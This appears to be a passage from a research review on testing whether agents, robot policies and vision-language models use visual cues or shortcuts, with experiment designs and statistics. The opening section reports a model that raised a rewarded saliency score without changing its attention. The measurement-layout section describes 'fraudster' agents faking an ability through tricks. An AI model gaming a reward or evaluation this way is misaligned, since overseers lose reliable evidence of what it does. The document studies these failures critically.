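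A model can raise φ without changing its attention. Suppose four patches receive attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model mentions the object in the last patch, φ is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it mentions the object in the second patch instead, φ is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Berger and colleagues found something like this. After training, the model wrote shorter reasoning that referred to larger regions. When they gave the models from before and after training the same text, the share of attention on the mentioned regions in the two rewarded heads was 46.2% for both. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a small but statistically clear change.

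Rewarding a saliency measure therefore weakens it as evidence. A high score before training might suggest that the model uses a region, but afterwards it may show only that the model has learned to score highly. Even if the model's attention had moved, only an intervention on the region could show whether the answer depends on it. Attention was also a doubtful guide before training. In four models that Berger and colleagues examined, the most attended patch was always in a corner of the image, whereas people marked regions nearer the centre as important.

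### Robots that learned by imitation

Vision-language-action models use the same kind of network to control robots. They receive camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and output movements. The robot policies below all learned by imitating demonstrations, so their failures are not evidence about training with reward, but they do show whether a large model can reach a high success rate while relying on a substitute cue.

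In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested several policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with different sets of household tasks. The table gives their success rates with the normal instruction and with an empty one.

| Policy (all trained by imitation) | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% → 6% | 92% → 22% | 88% → 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99% → 12% | 99% → 96% | 92% → 58% |
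| X-VLA | 99% → 10% | 99% → 60% | 96% → 48% |

The goal tasks share one scene, so a policy needs the instruction to know what to do. In the other sets, the scene often reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction for the object tasks. The image replaces the text here, whereas the text replaced the image in the geometry problems. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same pattern, but with 57% instead of 22% for π0.5 on object tasks, so the figures depend on the version of the model or the test.

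A policy can also *learn* without instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a cue-conflict test in which the scene suggested one task, the instruction named another, and the baseline policy followed the scene.

A policy can rely on the scene to choose a task without seeing where an object is. Grant and colleagues cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which slightly moving the objects reduced the success rate of two imitation-trained policies, OpenVLA and π0, to zero on every LIBERO task. π0.5 reached at most 38%. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that such policies also fail sharply when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's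 starting position changes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes an "instruction shortcut", in which the words lead directly to a learned movement even if the object has moved.

One explanation for these findings is that a policy uses whichever cue identifies the task and then repeats a movement that worked in the demonstrations. As with the arm and its fixed buttons, the policy has little need to find an object that is always in the same place.

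### Inside the robot policies

Grant and colleagues tried to confirm this by recording a policy's activations during one task and using them to overwrite its activations during another. π0.5 then followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though its camera showed the second scene. They conclude that the activations encode fixed positions in the workspace.

This result is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The researchers overwrote the last two layers of the part of π0.5 that produces movements, at every time step. Almost any policy would repeat a recorded movement if the activations just before its output were replaced. The edit shows that these layers carry the movement, but not that the policy normally ignores where the object is. In two other policies, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the rates were 52.1% and 57.0%, where 50% would mean no preference for either path.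 The tests with moved objects are better evidence because they don't alter the network.

Other researchers break the activations into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned patterns. The rebuilt activations can match the originals almost perfectly and still lack information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) captured 99.9% of the variation in one layer of OpenVLA, but success fell from 68% to zero when they replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at every layer they tested.

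Researchers also disagree about whether the features are general. Ahmed and colleagues cite Swann and colleagues' finding that most features respond only to particular episodes or scenes, as if the policy had memorised them. Ahmed's team argues that this result came partly from averaging over all parts of the input. When they analysed each part separately, they found features in OpenVLA that kept their meaning in new episodes. For 12 of 14 types of motion, forcing such a feature to a high value made the arm move in the predicted direction in at least 92% of steps. This is strong evidence that the features affect movement, but it doesn't show which visual cue normally activates a feature such as "move down".

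Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, masked or blurred parts of the camera views and measured how much worse π0.5 became at predicting the demonstrated movement. They then trained the policy to attend more to the regions where these changes hurt its predictions most. Average success on four precision tasks rose from 77.0% to 91.5%, and the share of attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. Attention rose partly because the policy was trained for it, as in Self-Saliency, but the success rate is a separate measurement. The training targets came from interventions on the image, so they reflected what the policy's predictions depended on, which is not always what they should depend on. If the original policy had relied on a shortcut, the same procedure could have taught it to attend to the shortcut more.

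## How to test what an agent has learned about a cue

In the published button experiment, the agents that scored lower had more of their saliency on the buttons, but nobody tested whether those agents could use what they saw. A few more experiments would answer that question, and several need no new training. All the results below for button-pressing agents are invented to show how a researcher would interpret each outcome.

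### Both groups on both tasks

In a cross-test, the researcher trains one group of agents with fixed buttons and another with moving buttons, then tests both groups on both versions of the task. The best measure is the share of trials that end in a correct press, because it leaves out any penalties in the reward.

| Trained with | Case A: fixed test | Case A: moving test | Case B: fixed test | Case B: moving test |
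|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buttons | 96% | 30% | 96% | 71% |
| Moving buttons | 62% | 60% | 62% | 60% |

In both cases, agents trained with fixed buttons score 96% in training, and agents trained with moving buttons score 60%. In case A, the second group scores twice as high as the first when the buttons move, which supports the claim that the second group is better grounded. Case B refutes that claim, because the first group loses 25 points when the buttons move but still outscores the second. More saliency on the buttons would then not indicate that an agent uses them better.

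A button that moves only a little may still overlap its old position, so an agent could hit it without seeing it. Both readings assume this can't happen. To check, the researcher can replay the arm's movements from trials with fixed buttons and count how often they would hit the shifted ones. If the replay succeeds in 28% of trials, the 30% in case A is almost no evidence that the agent uses sight, while the 71% in case B can't come from memory alone.

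A success rate also mixes up several kinds of failure. It's more informative to record where the fingertip first touches the panel. If the button has moved by ε, we can fit

landing point = old place + β ε

over many trials. An agent that reaches for the remembered place has a β of 0, and one that follows the button has a β of 1. If the button moves 10 centimetres to the right and the arm lands 9 centimetres further right, β is 0.9, even if the agent then presses too weakly to earn anything. The scatter around the line matters too. An agent that remembers the old place will land close to it every time, but an agent that the new picture has simply confused will land all over the panel. Both have a β near 0, and both would fail.

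The cross-test is easy to run because it needs only more episodes with existing agents, but it can't show what in the image guides the arm. The edge of the panel moves with the buttons, so an agent that follows the edge would also have a β of 1.

### When memory and the image disagree

Shifting the buttons by 10 centimetres is also a slightly unfair test, since only one group has practised it. Swapping two buttons is new to both groups. Suppose the red button is normally on the far left and the blue one is third from the left. The researcher swaps them and shows red on the display. An agent that relies on its memory of the arm movement will reach to the far left, and an agent that looks for the red button will reach to the third position.

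| Results of 100 trials with a red display | Far left | Third place | Elsewhere or no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-button agent, red on the left | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed-button agent, red in third place | 84 | 10 | 6 |
| Moving-button agent, red on the left | 62 | 2 | 36 |
| Moving-button agent, red in third place | 8 | 56 | 36 |

Reliance on the position of the red button is then

P(presses third place | red is there) − P(presses third place | red is on the left).

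The fixed-button agent's reliance is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the moving-button agent's is 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.54. The second figure understates how closely the agent follows the red button, because the agent often fails to press anything. If we count only the trials in which it pressed one of the two buttons, its reliance is 56/64 − 2/64, or 0.84, while the fixed-button agent's is still only about 0.10. We can safely leave out the failures here because there were 36 with either arrangement. If the agent had failed more often after the swap, the remaining trials would be a biased sample.

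The swap could still lead us to underrate an agent. If the buttons moved during training but kept their order, an agent could have learned to look for the leftmost button whenever the display is red. After a swap, it would go to the left, just like an agent that uses memory and ignores the image. Swapping and shifting the buttons in the same trial distinguishes the two agents, because the one that looks for the leftmost button will go to that button's new place.

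A simpler test is to remove the cue by making the buttons invisible in the image but leaving them solid, so that the arm can still press them. Suppose success then falls from 96% to 92% for fixed-button agents tested on fixed buttons, and from 60% to 12% for moving-button agents tested on moving ones. If hiding an unimportant object of the same size lowers success much less, the moving-button agents evidently need something in that part of the image. Blanking the display is a useful check on the whole procedure, because no agent should then choose the right button in much more than 25% of trials. If one does, it is getting the answer from another source.

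Masking proprioception is harder to interpret. To get from the fingertip to the button, the arm has to move by b − h, and proprioception supplies only h. Without it, an agent may miss because it can't locate its own hand, whether it sees the button or remembers where it is. It's better to falsify the reading than to delete it. If the researcher adds c to the reported position of the hand, an agent that relies on it will move by b − (h + c) and land at b − c. Zhao and colleagues used the same idea when they corrected a robot's reading of its own height. This test measures how much the agent relies on proprioception to locate its hand. To find out whether it locates the buttons from memory, the researcher has to move them.

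### Stiffer buttons that stay in place

To separate difficulty from redundancy, the researcher needs a task that is harder but leaves the sight of the buttons as redundant as before.

A task can be made harder without requiring more of the ability being tested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call one way of doing this "amalgamation". Their example is an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. This is much harder than a single addition but takes no more skill at arithmetic. Similarly, if an agent presses the right button in 96% of trials and its errors are independent, it would get ten in a row right in only 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, of attempts. Scoring the same agent on runs of ten instead of single trials would therefore lower its score by 30 points.

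For the arm, stiffer buttons are a reasonable choice. The full design has four groups of agents, one for each combination of ordinary or stiff buttons with fixed or moving ones. The researcher adjusts the stiffness until agents with stiff, fixed buttons succeed about as often as those with ordinary, moving ones. The table gives one possible outcome, with reliance calculated from the swap trials.

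| Buttons in training | Success in training | Reliance on the red button's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 96% | 0.10 |
| Stiff, fixed | 60% | 0.12 |
| Ordinary, moving | 60% | 0.84 |
| Stiff, moving | 35% | 0.82 |

Two of the groups have the same success rate, but their reliance on vision differs by 0.72. Difficulty alone did not increase the use of vision here. If the group with stiff, fixed buttons had reached a reliance of about 0.6, difficulty would explain much of the published difference.

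The comparison works only if stiffness doesn't make vision more useful. It might, because a stiff button may need to be hit squarely, and an agent that sees the button could aim better. To check, the researcher can train a few more agents with the buttons invisible from the start. If these agents do as well on the stiff, fixed buttons as agents that can see them, seeing the buttons is still redundant. If they do worse, the researcher should choose another kind of difficulty, such as weaker muscles.

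Researchers who can't train new groups can save copies of the fixed-button agents during training and use the copies that succeed in 60% of trials. This takes little extra work, but it compares partly trained agents with fully trained ones, so any difference in reliance on the cue could also come from the amount of practice. Comparing the worst fixed-button agents with the best moving-button agents is no better, since neither would be typical of its group.

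### Attention and damage, seed by seed

A difference between groups also doesn't show whether an attention profile measures reliance well, because moving the buttons might increase both saliency and reliance without one indicating the other. If saliency does indicate reliance, it should do so *within* each group as well. Among agents trained on the same task and differing only in their seeds, those that attend more to the buttons should lose more reward when the buttons disappear.

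Pooling the groups would be misleading. Suppose attention differs between the groups by 1.3 standard deviations and the loss from hiding the buttons differs by 3, but the two are unrelated within each group. With ten agents in each group, the pooled correlation would be 0.48, which is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but only because the groups differ on both measures.

Within a single group of ten agents, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to pass the same test. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Researchers would need about 29 agents in the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

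Measuring dependence on the buttons by the drop in success rate would make the poorest agents seem to depend on them least, whatever they had learned, because an agent that succeeds in 20% of trials can lose no more than 20 percentage points. The slope β avoids this problem because an agent can follow the buttons perfectly and still press badly. If the seeds hardly differ in attention, though, no measure will help, because a correlation near zero would reflect only that lack of variation.

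For Breakout, much of the necessary data already exists. Beylier and colleagues tested all ten agents of each algorithm with recoloured bricks after every million steps of training. They could check whether the DQN agents that attended most to the bricks also lost the most reward when the colours changed.

### How many agents to train

To compare the averages of two groups, a researcher can estimate the number of agents per group from

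n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The value 1.96 belongs to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The last term is a correction for small groups. For d = 1.3 this gives 15.7/1.69 + 1, or 10.3, so 11 agents per group. For d = 0.8 it gives 26, and for d = 0.5 it gives 64.

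So ten agents per group may look almost sufficient for the published effect of 1.31, but only if the true effect is that large, and the experiment couldn't establish that. An approximate 95% interval around an observed d is

d ± 1.96 √( 2/n + d²/(4n) ).

| Agents per group | Interval around d = 1.3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 to 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

Significant differences found in small experiments also tend to be overestimates. With ten per group, a difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.8, about 60% of such experiments would find no significant difference, and the rest would all overestimate the effect. Anyone repeating the button experiment should therefore plan for an effect smaller than 1.3.

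Many studies in this field use even fewer agents. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), which trains simulated robots to concentrate on part of the image, averages results over three seeds. Three seeds may be enough to show a large gain in learning speed, but in the table above the interval for three agents includes zero.

More test trials are a poor substitute for more agents. If success rates average 60% and have a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, testing ten agents on 100 trials each gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the group's average. Increasing the trials to 10,000 per agent reduces the error only to 3.2 points, while testing 20 agents on 100 trials each reduces it to 2.5.

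Four groups of 11 agents come to 44, and the seed-by-seed test would raise that to 116. If each agent took three days on one machine, the full programme would take nearly a year. A simpler arm might reduce that time, as the small maze did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Even then, comparing averages would reveal little about the occasional agent that behaves unlike all the others.

### Eye tests for agents

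Scores alone can be informative if the tests vary one visual property in small steps. Psychologists have long studied human vision this way, and in *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built a simulated laboratory for testing agents the same way. The agent stands in front of a large screen inside a 3D game world and answers by turning its gaze to one of the objects shown. It receives a reward of 1 for each correct trial and nothing otherwise.

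One test works like an optician's chart. The agent sees a ring with a gap in it, like the letter C, and has to report which way the gap faces. It moves up to a level with smaller rings if it gets at least 75% of the harder trials right, and down to a level with larger rings if it falls below 50% at its current level. Some trials always come from easier levels, so the researcher can plot accuracy against ring size.

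Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, a leading agent of the time, which received images of 84 by 84 pixels. As they expected, it did worse than a person who saw the test at 640 by 640 pixels, but it also did worse than a person who saw the test at 84 by 84. The smaller image therefore contained the necessary information, but the agent didn't use it. We can't infer how much detail an agent sees from the resolution of its input.

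Despite its poor acuity, UNREAL did about as well as the human observer at telling a swirl of paired dots from a random scatter. The researchers added increasing numbers of stray dots, and both observers needed about half of the dots to belong to the pattern to tell the two apart. Both also failed when each pair consisted of one black dot and one white one.

The acuity result led Leibo and colleagues to ask whether UNREAL learned about small objects as readily as large ones. It learned to point at a large letter faster than at a small one. When they offered it a target worth 2 points and a lure worth 1, it usually learned to choose the target if both were the same size, but tended to settle on the lure if the lure was larger. They suspect this happens because every part of the image contributes to the same weights in a convolutional network, so an object that covers more of the image produces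 a larger learning signal. An agent trained on a visual task may therefore learn the wrong cue simply because it's bigger.

They then gave UNREAL a crude fovea, which keeps more detail in the centre of the image than at the edges. The agent's scores rose in all eight levels of a laser-tag game where players usually look straight at their targets. This result fits their explanation, but the larger objects may not be the only cause. The new images were 168 by 168 pixels before the fovea reduced them to 84 by 84, so the agent also received extra detail at the centre.

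The same method would suit the button task. The researcher could fade the buttons into the panel step by step and fit the usual curve

P(x) = g + (1 − g − m) / (1 + e^(−(x − t)/w)),

where P(x) is the success rate at contrast x. Here g is the success rate with invisible buttons, m is the failure rate with fully visible ones, t is the threshold at which success is halfway between those extremes, and w sets how gradual the rise is. In the invented results above, the moving-button agents would have g = 0.12 and m = 0.40, so their curve climbs from 12% to 60%. The fixed-button agents would have g = 0.92 and m = 0.04, and their curve would be almost flat. As Leibo and colleagues point out, a flat curve means that the property has no effect on performance. The clumsiness of the arm goes into m and no longer hides what the agent can see.

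Fading the buttons doesn't require retraining the agent, but most Psychlab tests do. Agents that don't understand language can't follow instructions, so Leibo and colleagues had to train UNREAL on each test by reward. Their results show what an agent of this design can learn to see when its reward depends on seeing it, but not which cues an agent already trained on another task relies on.

A failure can also be ambiguous. UNREAL performed at chance when it had to judge the direction of moving dots, even when the motion was as clear as possible. It may be unable to detect such motion, or it may never have learned what the task required. Researchers taught monkeys the same task in four stages, starting with looking at a fixed point. The human data are also limited, because the only observer was one of the paper's authors.

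### Inferring abilities from graded tasks

Psychophysics isolates one property at a time, but most interesting tasks need several abilities at once. Suppose that an agent presses the right button only if it both finds the button and presses hard enough:

P(success) = P(finds it) × P(presses it).

One agent may find the button in 60% of trials and press it successfully in 95% of those, while another finds it in 95% of trials and presses it successfully in 60% of those. Both succeed in 57% of trials. If the researcher makes the button so light that any touch counts, the success rates become 60% and 95%. Adding this one easier version is enough to show that the first agent mostly fails at finding the button and the second at pressing it.

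Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a general method, which they call a measurement layout. Researchers describe each task by its demands, such as how far away a reward is and how small it looks. They then write down how abilities and demands combine to produce success. In simplified form, the model for an agent that searches for rewards in a 3D arena is

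P(success) = σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − smallness),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when an ability just matches its demand. A computer then works backwards from the agent's successes and failures to the abilities that would best explain them, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from a public contest, using 69 tasks and without knowing how the agents worked. For one agent that succeeded on 54% of the tasks, they estimated a navigation ability of 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale up to 5.3 and a visual ability of 0.92 ± 0.44 on a scale up to 1.9. These margins are wide because 69 results are too few to estimate several unknowns precisely. Even so, for agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, the method predicted success on new tasks better than the agent's overall success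 rate did.

Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on tasks about object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it's out of sight. The other team had to describe the agents from the results alone, and got about 75% of them right. It was good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise able agent, but it failed to identify the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible.

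That failure matters for visual cues because a fraudster is an agent that uses a shortcut. The method could not detect the shortcut because the model included no demand that distinguished it from the real ability. Another artificial agent understood hidden objects only when they were under cups. The model did not include the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad with platforms. Like an attention profile, a measurement layout can attribute an agent's behaviour only to the categories that researchers have included.

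*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed Melting Pot, a contest in which teams of agents play games that often call for cooperation. The researchers estimated seven social abilities from results in 51 test scenarios. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates than some of the leaders for both reciprocity and following conventions. The leaders did especially well in scenarios that required none of the seven abilities, and the winner had used a hand-written policy tailored to particular games.

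In their model, the expected score is the product of seven factors, one for each ability. Each factor equals the agent's ability θ if the scenario demands that ability, and a "base chance" ρ if it doesn't. An agent with ρ = 0.9 should therefore score 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, when nothing is demanded, and 0.9⁶ × θ when one ability is. The scores provide direct information about the ratio θ/ρ, the factor by which a demand changes the expected score. The estimates also depend on which demands the researchers kept. They dropped duplicates and demands that were not associated with lower scores, leaving 7 of the original 16. Some of the remaining demands appeared in only a few scenarios.

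The method doesn't work for every agent. Tešić and colleagues interpreted profiles only for entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) did the same for a contest between language-model agents, and reported that for some agents every model's predictions were worse than those of a simple baseline.

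Labelling demands by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating scales and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rated more than 19,000 questions in a similar way in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They found that hard questions tend to demand many abilities at once, which makes the abilities difficult to tell apart, and they had to merge 16 of them into eight. Redundant cues cause the same problem in training. If the buttons that move are always the stiff ones, no analysis of the scores can show whether an agent fails because it sees poorly or because it presses too weakly.

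Prunty and colleagues also found that one agent's results can't determine its overall level of ability, because the predictions stay the same if every ability goes up and the general ease of the tasks goes down by the same amount. In a trial with 20 simulated agents, they recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92 with the truth), but hardly recovered the overall level (0.12). When they assumed that the tasks were equally easy for all the agents, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. However, they used the same model to simulate the answers and to analyse them, and they acknowledge that such a trial can't show whether real agents combine their abilities in the way the model assumes.
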